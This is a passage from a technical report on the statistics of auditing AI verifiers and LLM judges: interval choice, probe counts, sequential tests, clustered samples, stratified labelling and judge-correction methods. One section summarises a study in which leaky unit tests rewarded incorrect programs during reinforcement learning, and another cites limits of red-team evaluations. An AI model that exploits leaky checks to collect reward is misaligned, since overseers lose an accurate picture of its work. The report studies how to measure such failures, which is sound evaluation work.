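| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% | 1.6% to 11.3% |

If an audit of 100 probes finds no errors, the Wald interval has zero width, as if the probes had proved the verifier perfect. When the true error rate is 1%, this happens in 37% of audits, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models with accuracies anywhere from 0 to 100% and found that, with 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage is worse for good verifiers because their error rates are close to zero.

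The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed one. It keeps every *f* that satisfies |*k*/*n* − *f*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*). Solving for *f* gives the endpoints:

(*k* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly, so it contains the true rate in at least 95% of audits whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends it for a single rate after simulating evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, because they were too narrow nearly everywhere in the simulations. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating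 Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson more accurate than Wald or the basic bootstrap.

The Wilson interval is a good choice for describing an error rate, but Clopper–Pearson is safer for showing that the rate is below a limit. If no errors are found, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound falls below 1% after 268 probes, while the Clopper–Pearson bound requires 299. A verifier with a true error rate of 1% has a 6.8% chance of making no errors in 268 probes, so using the Wilson bound would wrongly pass it more often than the intended 5%.

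### Estimating a rate

For an estimate within a margin *h* of the true rate at 95% confidence, the approximate number of wrong outputs is:

*n* = 1.96² × *f*(1 − *f*) / *h*²

If the true error rate is 5%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes about 457 probes, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 1,825. Halving the margin quadruples the number of probes. The formula uses the normal approximation, which is good enough for planning here because 457 probes should contain about 23 errors. If they contain exactly 23, the Wilson interval runs from 3.4% to 7.4%.

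The auditor has to guess *f* in advance, perhaps from a small pilot, and should choose a margin that suits the guess. A margin of 2 percentage points is of little use for a rate near 1%, and estimating that rate to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 wrong outputs.

### Showing that a rate is below a limit

A deployer who only needs to know that the rate is below 1% can get by with far fewer probes. The exact upper confidence bound is the value of *f* at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors is 5%. When there are no errors, that probability is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting it to 0.05 gives the zero-error bound:

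upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f* when *f* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For example, 100 probes without an error give an upper bound of 2.95%, compared with 3% from the rule.

For a given limit *L*, the auditor needs ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *L*) probes, rounded up to a whole number. If the audit allows some errors, the auditor adds the probabilities of each permitted number of errors.

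| Errors allowed | Limit 5% | Limit 1% | Limit 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

A lower confidence level requires fewer probes. In *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates policies for simulated robots, about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to support a 5% limit on the failure rate at 90% confidence.

An upper bound on the error rate is more informative than a report that no errors occurred. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluator that falsely admitted none of 20 components. The paper gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate and notes that the evaluator may still have false positives. That limit was low enough because the tolerance set in advance was 20%.

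A 95% bound means that a verifier exactly at the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a verifier that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit. How much a pass should change the deployer's mind also depends on how often a good verifier passes.

### What a strict test costs a good verifier

A verifier with a true false-accept rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance (0.995^299) of passing the zero-error test, which requires 299 probes without an error. To have an 80% chance of passing, a verifier would need a true rate of about 0.075%.

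Allowing some errors makes good verifiers less likely to fail the test, but the test then needs more probes to keep the same protection against bad ones. In each row below, a verifier with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Probes | Pass rate at a true 0.5% | Pass rate at a true 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
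| 12 | about 1,940 | 82% | over 99% |

The zero-error test is therefore suitable only when the deployer expects the true rate to be far below the limit. If the deployer expects a rate of about half the limit, they should plan for nearly 2,000 wrong outputs or accept that the audit will probably fail.

A verifier at 0.5% passes the 299-probe test 4.5 times as often as one at 1%, so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the better rate by 4.5. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same calculation for tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. For the same two rates, it takes 458 trials without a harmful output to change the odds tenfold. A clean result is much weaker evidence about rarer events. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would still give a clean result on 59% of 520-prompt benchmarks.

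### From wrong outputs to random labels

An auditor who draws random outputs from the policy doesn't know which are wrong until someone labels them, so the expected number of labels is the number of wrong outputs the audit needs divided by the base error rate.

| Base error rate | Labels to find 299 wrong outputs, on average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 598 |
| 20% | 1,495 |
| 5% | 5,980 |

Auditing a verifier takes more labels when its policy is better, because fewer of the outputs are wrong. At a base error rate of 20%, a sample of 1,495 outputs contains 299 wrong ones on average, so it has only about an even chance of containing at least that many. The auditor should plan for about 1,630 labels to have a 95% chance of finding 299 wrong outputs. The auditor can also use the labels on correct outputs to measure the false-reject rate.

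Limiting the share of accepted outputs that are wrong takes fewer labels. The auditor can sample only accepted outputs, and finding no wrong ones among 299 is enough for a 1% limit. But this is a weaker claim about the verifier when most outputs are correct. If 20% of all outputs are wrong and the verifier rejects 5% of the correct ones, a 1% wrong share among accepted outputs corresponds to a false-accept rate of 3.8%.

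### Comparing two verifiers

Showing that one verifier is better than another usually takes more probes than showing that either is below a limit. Both measurements are uncertain, and the difference may be small. With separate samples, the approximate number for each verifier is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

Here 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Kaur reports that distinguishing rates of 1% and 0.5% takes 3,679 trials per group, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Comparing two verifiers therefore takes at least 7,358 trials in total.

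Running both verifiers on the same outputs saves labels, because each label serves for both decisions. It can also make the comparison more precise. McNemar's test uses only the wrong outputs on which the verifiers disagree. If the verifiers are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The probability that five disagreements all favour a verifier chosen in advance is then 1/32, or 3.1%, which is low enough for a one-sided test at 5%.

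Suppose verifier A accepts 1% of wrong outputs, and verifier B accepts half of those and no other wrong outputs. They then disagree on 0.5% of wrong outputs, and B is right each time. About 1,340 shared probes give an 80% chance of at least five disagreements. If the two verifiers make unrelated errors, the shared sample still has to contain roughly 3,700 wrong outputs, but a second sample doesn't have to be labelled.

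Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired comparisons on small samples. Arawjo tested it against alternatives and found that Bonett and Price's adjusted Wald interval had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster. For significance testing, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and is less conservative than the exact test.

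### Probes that share a task

The sample sizes above assume independent probes, but auditors often collect several outputs for each task. If the unit tests for a task miss a common bug, they may accept many of the wrong programs written for that task, and ten such programs then provide little more information than one.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied reinforcement learning that uses test suites with this weakness. The study used MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks, with rewards from the original tests in one condition and from the extra tests in the other. Both conditions used the same tasks, settings, random seeds and number of training steps (400), and each had five runs.

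Before training, Zhang ran a "static audit" to predict where the original tests would fail, drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both the original tests and the extra tests on them. Among the programs that pass a task's original tests, the share that fail the extra ones is the task's leakiness. This is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, with the extra tests supplying the labels.

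The audit predicted well which tasks would reward incorrect programs. During training with the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the 77 leaky tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between leakiness and the share of rewarded programs that failed was 0.80. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and found correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

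The audit's estimates for individual tasks were much less certain. On one task, only four of the 16 programs passed the original tests, and all four also passed the extra ones, so the measured leakiness was zero. But the exact two-sided 95% interval for four trials without an error extends to 60%, and in training, more than half of the rewarded programs on that task failed the extra tests. A few samples per task can rank a group of tasks well but still give very imprecise estimates for each one.

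The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did little measurable harm to the model's performance on new tasks. The model trained with the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher on those tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests mostly rewarded errors the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. The experiment covers only small models and short tasks.

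Zhang also examined all 2,821 of the first model's programs that were rewarded but failed the extra tests, using written rules that a person had approved. Of these, 1,342 (47.57%) were actually wrong. Most of the rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code or used an invalid input.

If the 2,821 records were independent, the 95% interval would run from 45.7% to 49.4%. Zhang instead reports 36.4% to 60.5%, from a task-cluster bootstrap. This method repeatedly draws tasks with replacement, includes all the records of each drawn task, and recalculates the share. The wider interval reflects how much the share might change with a different set of tasks. Zhang classified all 2,821 records, so the share among those records has no such uncertainty.

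The effective sample size is the number of independent records that would give the same precision. The interval's half-width is (60.5 − 36.4)/2, or 12.05 points. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 6.15 points, or 0.0615. For independent records, the squared standard error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so:

*n* = (0.4757 × 0.5243) / 0.0615² ≈ 66

The 2,821 records are therefore about as informative as 66 independent ones. The ratio of the two numbers, about 43, is the design effect. Part of the lost information is due to a few tasks that contribute a large fraction of the records. These tasks also affect the estimate. When Zhang calculated the share for each task and averaged the results, the estimate was 80.8% instead of 47.57%. The higher figure describes a typical task, and the lower one describes a typical rewarded program that failed the extra tests.

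An auditor planning a study can approximate the design effect as 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of probes per task and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same task. With 25 probes per task and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so a sample of 299 probes gives about as much information as 88 independent ones.

Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary from task to task, is more appropriate. If 299 wrong outputs come from 30 tasks and the verifier accepts none, the upper bound ranges from 1% if the outputs are independent to 9.5% if the verifier always treats every wrong output on a task alike, which leaves only 30 independent observations.

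Adjusting the interval for clustering works poorly when there are few tasks. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the standard correction still gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, while intervals from a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. Anglin found that formula-based intervals need adjustments to both the sample size and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of clusters.

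Drawing more tasks and fewer outputs from each is usually better. Drawing one random output from each randomly chosen task removes the dependence between probes entirely. Clustering also matters less when the deployer cares only about a fixed list of tasks. If the auditor picks a task from that list at random for every probe, the draws are independent even if some tasks come up more than once.

The unit of counting should match the claim. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. Since Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, this count can be used to estimate how many prompts can produce a harmful response, but not what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

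### Looking at the results early

Ordinary intervals are not valid if the auditor checks labels as they arrive, as they often do, one at a time, and stops once the result looks good enough. Suppose an auditor tests for a 5% error limit with 59 probes, where no errors are allowed, and finds one. The auditor extends the sample to 93 probes, where one error is allowed, and after another error to 124, where two are allowed. Each step is a valid test by itself, but a verifier with a true error rate of 5% now has three chances to pass, and it passes at one of them 9.3% of the time.

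The error rate rises with the number of looks. According to the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, in a test on normally distributed data with a nominal error rate of 5%, five equally spaced looks raise the actual rate to 14.2%, 100 looks to 37.4%, and 1,000 looks to 53%. *CORE-RL* suggests extending the sample only while early results leave certification achievable. This saves effort when certification is unachievable, but an auditor who can also stop early with a pass needs a method that accounts for the repeated looks.

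One remedy is to plan the looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each. Dividing a 5% threshold equally among three looks gives each a threshold of 1.67% and raises the number of error-free probes needed for a 5% limit from 59 to 80. This requires slightly more probes than necessary, because later looks reuse the earlier data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes an exact calculation for ten looks. Without correction, the tests' overall error rate was nearly 20%, and a threshold of 1.07% at each look reduced it to 5%.

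Wald's sequential probability ratio test (1945) lets the auditor decide after each probe whether to pass the verifier, fail it or continue. The auditor chooses an acceptable false-accept rate *f*₀ and an unacceptable rate *f*₁, then keeps a score, starting at zero. Each false accept adds ln(*f*₁/*f*₀), and each correct rejection adds ln((1 − *f*₁)/(1 − *f*₀)), which is negative. Let α be the permitted chance of failing a verifier at *f*₀, and β the permitted chance of passing one at *f*₁. The verifier fails when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and passes when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

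With *f*₀ = 0.5%, *f*₁ = 1%, α = 20% and β = 5%, each false accept adds 0.693 to a running total and each rejection subtracts 0.00504. The verifier passes if the total falls to −2.77 and fails if it reaches 1.56. A verifier that makes no errors passes after 551 probes, and each error adds about 138. Wald's approximations give an average of about 1,230 probes if the true rate is 0.5% and 690 if it is 1%, compared with about 1,940 for the fixed test with similar error rates. An individual audit can run much longer than average, so the deployer should decide in advance what to do if the budget runs out.

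*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) notes that Wald's test is optimal for choosing between two exact hypotheses. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to pass/fail tests of AI agents, but its proof of error control assigns the conclusions to the wrong boundaries. Anyone implementing the test should check that false accepts move the score toward the fail boundary.

An auditor who wants an interval at every step can use a confidence sequence. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) defines it as a series of intervals that, with a stated probability such as 95%, all contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the auditor can stop at any time for any reason.

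Hsu and Shekhar build their sequences from running scores called test supermartingales. To test a 1% limit, for example, an auditor could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.998/0.99 for each wrong output the verifier rejects, and multiply it by 0.2 for each one it accepts. If the true rate of accepting wrong outputs is 1% or higher, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every label and declare the rate below 1% if it reaches 20. Reaching 20 takes 373 probes if the verifier accepts no wrong outputs, and each one it accepts adds about 200 probes.

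These multipliers suit a verifier whose true rate is about 0.2%. A different guess would give different multipliers. A bad guess makes the test slower but still valid. For example, if the true rate is 0.5%, this score does not tend to grow. Repeating the procedure for every candidate rate and keeping those whose score has not reached 20 produces the confidence sequence.

Simpler formulas can require far more probes than necessary when errors are rare. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) divides the total error probability δ over all sample sizes, giving size *n* a share of 6δ/(π²*n*²), and applies Hoeffding's inequality at each. With δ = 5% and no errors observed, its upper bound on the error rate falls below 1% only after about 139,000 probes. A tighter formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) needs about 32,300. Most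 of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much variation as an error rate near 50% would produce. Even if the bound is checked only once, at a sample size fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 15,000 probes, while the exact binomial bound needs 299.

Early stopping can save many trials when the goal is an estimate. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a Bayesian method that stops when its interval becomes narrow enough or stops shrinking. In nine evaluations of about 2,000 trials each, it removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the score by at most 2.2 percentage points. As a safeguard, the method requires an interval five times narrower when the measured rate is below 1%, but none of the nine evaluations had a rate that low. The evaluations also ran each item ten times, so some of the savings came from skipping repeats, which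 an audit of a unit-test suite does not have.

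## Getting more from each label by uneven sampling and correction

When a policy is wrong 20% of the time, four out of five random labels go to correct outputs, which contribute nothing to an estimate of the false-accept rate. An auditor can do better by drawing informative outputs more often, or by running a cheap judge on everything and correcting its decisions with a few human labels. Either way, the auditor has to know how likely each output was to receive a human label.

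### Weighting by the chance of selection

The inclusion probability π_i is the chance that output *i* enters the labelled sample. Let z_i be 1 if the output has the property of interest, such as being wrong and accepted, and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each labelled output's z_i by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

estimated total = Σ z_i / π_i

Output *i* adds z_i/π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is z_i, so the estimate is unbiased for any inclusion probabilities, as long as they are known and greater than zero.

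In the running example, the verifier accepts 770 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and rejects 230, of which 190 are wrong. Suppose the auditor labels half of the accepted outputs and a tenth of the rejected ones. On average, this finds 5 wrong outputs among the accepted and 19 among the rejected. Each accepted output counts for 2 and each rejected one for 10, so the estimated totals are 10 and 190, and the false-accept rate is 10/200, or 5%. Without the weights it would appear to be 5/24, or 21%. (A ratio of two unbiased totals has a small bias of its own, which fades as the sample grows.)

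*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views times the sum of a risk score and a small constant. The constant ensures that items with a risk score of zero can still be selected, and items without a score receive a typical one. Because the risk score is never used as a label, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

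Very unequal weights waste labels because they reduce the effective sample size, which is commonly approximated as the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. If 99 outputs have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is only 3.9. Dobi and colleagues therefore advise raising the influence of the risk score only until the sample contains enough violations, while checking that the effective sample size stays above a target.

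Misleading scores can make uneven sampling worse than random sampling, because errors that the scores miss are rarely sampled and carry very large weights when they are. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared several designs on six classification tasks. On a breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, sampling by score was 0.92 times as efficient as random sampling, while sampling by score within groups was 1.65 times as efficient. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, sampling by score within groups was about 9 times as efficient as random sampling. But on another digits dataset, it was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while sampling by score alone was 3.4 times as efficient.

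Weighting cannot correct for outputs with an inclusion probability of zero. Suppose the labelling tool can't display 50 of the 770 accepted outputs, and the auditor has labelled all the others and found 10 wrong outputs among the accepted and 190 among the rejected. If the 50 hidden outputs are all correct, the false-accept rate is 10/200, or 5%. If they are all wrong, it is 60/250, or 24%. Only labels on the hidden outputs could narrow this range. The auditor can report the whole range or limit the claim to outputs that the tool can display.

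### Dividing labels among strata

A stratum is a group of outputs that the auditor can identify before labelling, such as those from one kind of task. If stratum *j* makes up a share W_j of all outputs and has an error rate p_j, the overall rate is Σ W_j p_j. The auditor estimates each p_j from a random sample within the stratum. With n_j labels in each stratum, the variance of the overall estimate is:

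variance = Σ W_j² p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j

Proportional allocation gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of the outputs. Neyman allocation minimises the variance for a given number of labels by making n_j proportional to W_j √(p_j(1 − p_j)). It gives more labels to strata that are large or have error rates near 50%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares these rules for estimating a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark. The strata were ranges of the model's stated confidence, which was poorly calibrated but still separated better answers from worse ones. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when each stratum received the same number of labels, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Simple random sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation did badly because most answers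 fell into one or two strata.

Neyman allocation requires the error rates that the audit is meant to find, so the auditor first labels a small pilot sample from each stratum. Averaging the pilot and later labels together would bias the estimate. If a pilot happens to contain no errors, the stratum receives few further labels and the pilot keeps a large weight in the average. If the pilot contains several errors, the stratum receives more labels, which dilute the pilot result. The paper avoids this bias by counting the pilot outputs as labeled and using only the later labels to estimate the error rate among the remaining outputs.

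### Sampling by verdict

The verifier's decision divides outputs into two strata at no extra cost. Let *a* be the accept rate, s_A the wrong share of accepted outputs and s_R the wrong share of rejected outputs. Then:

false-accept rate = *a* s_A / (*a* s_A + (1 − *a*) s_R)

In the running example, *a* = 0.77, s_A = 0.013 and s_R = 0.826. The numerator is 0.010 and the denominator is 0.010 + 0.190, which gives 5%.

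Almost all the uncertainty comes from the accepted outputs. If s_A were 2% instead of 1.3%, the false-accept rate would be 7.5%. If s_R were 75% instead of 82.6%, the rate would change only to 5.5%. With equal numbers of labels in the two strata, the accepted outputs contribute 361 times as much variance as the rejected ones. The best ratio of labels is the square root of the variance ratio, so the auditor should label 19 accepted outputs for every rejected one.

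The table shows the approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, that 1,000 labels give for a true false-accept rate of 5%.

| How the auditor divides 1,000 labels | Base error rate 20% | Base error rate 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring verdicts | ±3.0 | ±1.5 |
| In proportion to the size of each stratum | ±2.9 | ±1.3 |
| Half accepted, half rejected | ±3.6 | ±0.9 |
| 95% accepted, 5% rejected | ±2.7 | ±0.7 |

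The best division of labels between accepted and rejected outputs matches the precision of random sampling with 20% fewer labels when the base error rate is 20%, and with 80% fewer when it is 80%. The saving is larger in the second case because only 23% of random labels would fall on accepted outputs, compared with 77% in the first. An even split is worse than random sampling when the policy is usually right.

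The 50 labels on rejected outputs are also enough to estimate the false-reject rate. At a base error rate of 20%, they give a margin of about 2.9 points, because correct outputs are fairly common among rejected outputs (17.4%).

Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues used the same idea in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* to audit language models that grade how relevant a document is to a search. They stratified by the model's own grade, sampled the strata in proportion to their size and estimated the model's average error to within 0.05. In one case, this took 246 human labels instead of 1,045. Stratifying by the model's confidence as well reduced the number by up to 86%. These savings may be somewhat overstated, because the method stops sampling once a Wald interval is narrow enough, and Wald intervals can be too narrow.

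The best division also depends on what the auditor wants to estimate. When Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, stratifying the same document collection increased the number of labels required in every case, once from 1,298 to 3,025. Over 85% of the documents were in one stratum, and the estimator for κ requires a substantial sample from every stratum.

### Correcting a judge's accept rate

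Sampling by verdict estimates the verifier's error rates. Once those are known, the auditor can work backwards from an accept rate to the policy's accuracy, for example on a new batch of tasks. Solving the first identity in this report for accuracy gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical tests:

accuracy = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

With an accept rate of 77% and error rates of 5%, accuracy is 0.72/0.90, or 80%.

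The error rates come from labelled samples, so the corrected figure has more uncertainty than the accept rate alone. Suppose the judge has decided on *n* outputs, and the auditor has separately labelled m_W wrong outputs and m_C correct ones. Lee and colleagues start from this standard error:

√( *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *e*² *f*(1 − *f*)/m_W + (1 − *e*)² *r*(1 − *r*)/m_C ) / (1 − *r* − *f*)

Adding more automatic decisions shrinks only the first term. To make the interval reliable in small samples, the method adds one imaginary correct decision and one imaginary error to each labelled group, adds about two accepts and two rejects to the *n* decisions, and shifts the interval's centre slightly. In simulations with 200 labels, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

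They also derive a rule for dividing the labels:

m_W / m_C ≈ (1/*a* − 1) × √(*f*/*r*)

The auditor estimates *f* and *r* from a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind. In the running example, the rule divides 200 labels into 46 wrong outputs and 154 correct ones. Filling these quotas can take extra labels, but the problem is small here because 200 random labels would give about 40 wrong outputs and 160 correct ones.

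An auditor who is paying for human labels may do better to skip the judge and report the share of labelled outputs that are correct. Lee and colleagues work out when this is more precise, assuming unlimited judge decisions and randomly drawn labels. For a judge with 5% error rates in both directions, human labels alone are more precise if the policy's accuracy is below about 6% or above about 94%. With 10% error rates, they are better below 17% or above 83%. If both error rates exceed 14.6%, human labels alone are always better. When nearly every output is correct, the share found correct varies little from one human-labelled sample to another, while uncertainty about the judge's error rates can exceed the share of wrong outputs.

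On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The correction can make a good judge's rankings worse. With GPT-4.1 as the judge and a tenth of the data labelled, uncorrected scores ranked six chatbots correctly in 86% of trials, and corrected scores did so in 46%. With 40% of the data labelled, uncorrected scores ranked them correctly in 61% of trials and corrected scores in 75%.

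### When the corrected rate is negative

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) audited language models that recommend products, films and businesses. A judge checked whether each recommended title existed in a catalogue, and Ravikumar used 201 human labels to measure the judge's errors. On MovieLens, a film catalogue, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave three of four models a negative share of non-existent titles. Ravikumar attributes this to the judge's specificity (the share of non-existent titles it rejects), which was estimated from only three labels.

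The published error rates suggest a different cause. They imply that the judge rejected all three non-existent titles but also 1 of the 40 labelled titles that did exist. The estimated false-reject rate is therefore 2.5%, which the correction subtracts from each model's raw rate before dividing by 0.975.

| Model | Titles the judge rejected | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.6% | −1.9% |
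| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | −1.3% |
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | −0.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The exact 95% interval for one error in 40 is 0.06% to 13%, so the judge's mistakes could account for nearly all of the rejected titles or only a few. The three labels are also too few to rule out that the judge accepts as many as 71% of non-existent titles. This uncertainty affects the size of the corrected rates, but it cannot make a negative rate positive as long as the judge is better than chance. Rounding the negative values up to zero would hide the problem. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

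The correction matters most for rare events, where it is also hardest to make. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content makes the measured rate nearly twice the true rate. They apply the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. Estimating such a small false positive rate takes thousands of labels on acceptable content.

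### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's accept rate without estimating the judge's two error rates separately. It takes the accept rate on a large unlabelled set and adds the average of the human label minus the judge's decision on a small labelled set. Correct and accepted count as 1, and wrong and rejected count as 0. In 200 random labels from the running example, the judge rejects about 8 correct outputs and accepts about 2 wrong ones. The average difference is (8 − 2)/200, or 3 points, and adding it to the 77% accept rate gives an estimate that 80% of outputs are correct.

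A tuned version called PPI++ gives the judge's decisions less weight when they are less informative. The table compares the methods for estimating the running example's 80% accuracy, assuming unlimited judge decisions.

| Method | Margin with 200 labels | Labels for a margin of ±5.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.4 points | 73 |
| PPI | ±3.1 points | 61 |
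| PPI++ | ±2.9 points | 54 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order between PPI and Rogan–Gladen holds generally in large samples, and that no method beats a well-tuned PPI++ for binary decisions. Their results assume that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being evaluated.

Without that assumption, Rogan–Gladen can be safer. Suppose half the answers in the labelled set are correct, while the policy is right 80% of the time. The judge's two kinds of error cancel out in the labelled set, so PPI makes no correction and reports 77%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 80%, because it uses the error rates within each group. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But it keeps this advantage only if the judge has the same error rates on both sets, which may stop being true once the policy changes.

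### A judge no better than the model

The number of labels PPI++ can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's decisions and the true labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that with uniform random sampling and binary decisions, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make *n* labels worth more than *n*/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone. It also proves that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the model is right, so such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

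A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. The judge's errors are the wrong outputs it accepts plus the correct outputs it rejects. The model's errors are the wrong outputs the judge accepts plus the wrong outputs it rejects. If the judge makes at least as many errors as the model, then it must reject at least as many correct outputs as wrong ones. Let *t* be the wrong share of rejected outputs, which is therefore at most one half, and let *j* be the judge's reject rate. Then:

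ρ² = [(*t* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)] × [((1 − *f*) − *j*) / (1 − *j*)]

For a judge better than chance, the first factor is at most *t*, and the second is at most 1. Their product cannot exceed one half.

High agreement between a judge and the labels does not guarantee that the judge will save any labels. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the labels 95% of the time, but its decisions give no information about which answers are right. In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues found that binary judges reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

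The limit is higher when checking an output is easier than producing it. If the verifier makes ε times as many errors as the policy, the maximum factor is 2/ε. In the running example, the verifier is wrong on 5% of outputs and the policy on 20%, so the limit is 8, but the actual factor is 3.7.

### Why studies report different savings

| Study | What the labels estimate | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* | A model's accuracy | 6 of 56 model–judge pairs save labels, by a factor of 1.45 at best |
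| Lee and colleagues | A chatbot's win rate | None of seven judges saves labels on Chatbot Arena |
| Merlo and colleagues | A judge's average error | Up to 86% fewer labels |
| Marsigli and Lopez de Haro | A classifier's error rate | About 9 times as efficient on MNIST |

Two other studies from 2026 give more optimistic estimates for judges. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a judge reduces the number of labels needed by about R² × 100%, where R² corresponds to ρ². Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates that 65 human labels and 2,000 judge ratings can replace 200 human labels if R² is 0.7. Even with unlimited judge ratings, 60 human labels would still be needed. These are planning formulas, and the R² of 0.7 is an assumption. Dorner and colleagues' proven limit implies that, for right-or-wrong labels, only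 a judge more accurate than the model it evaluates could reach an R² of 0.7.

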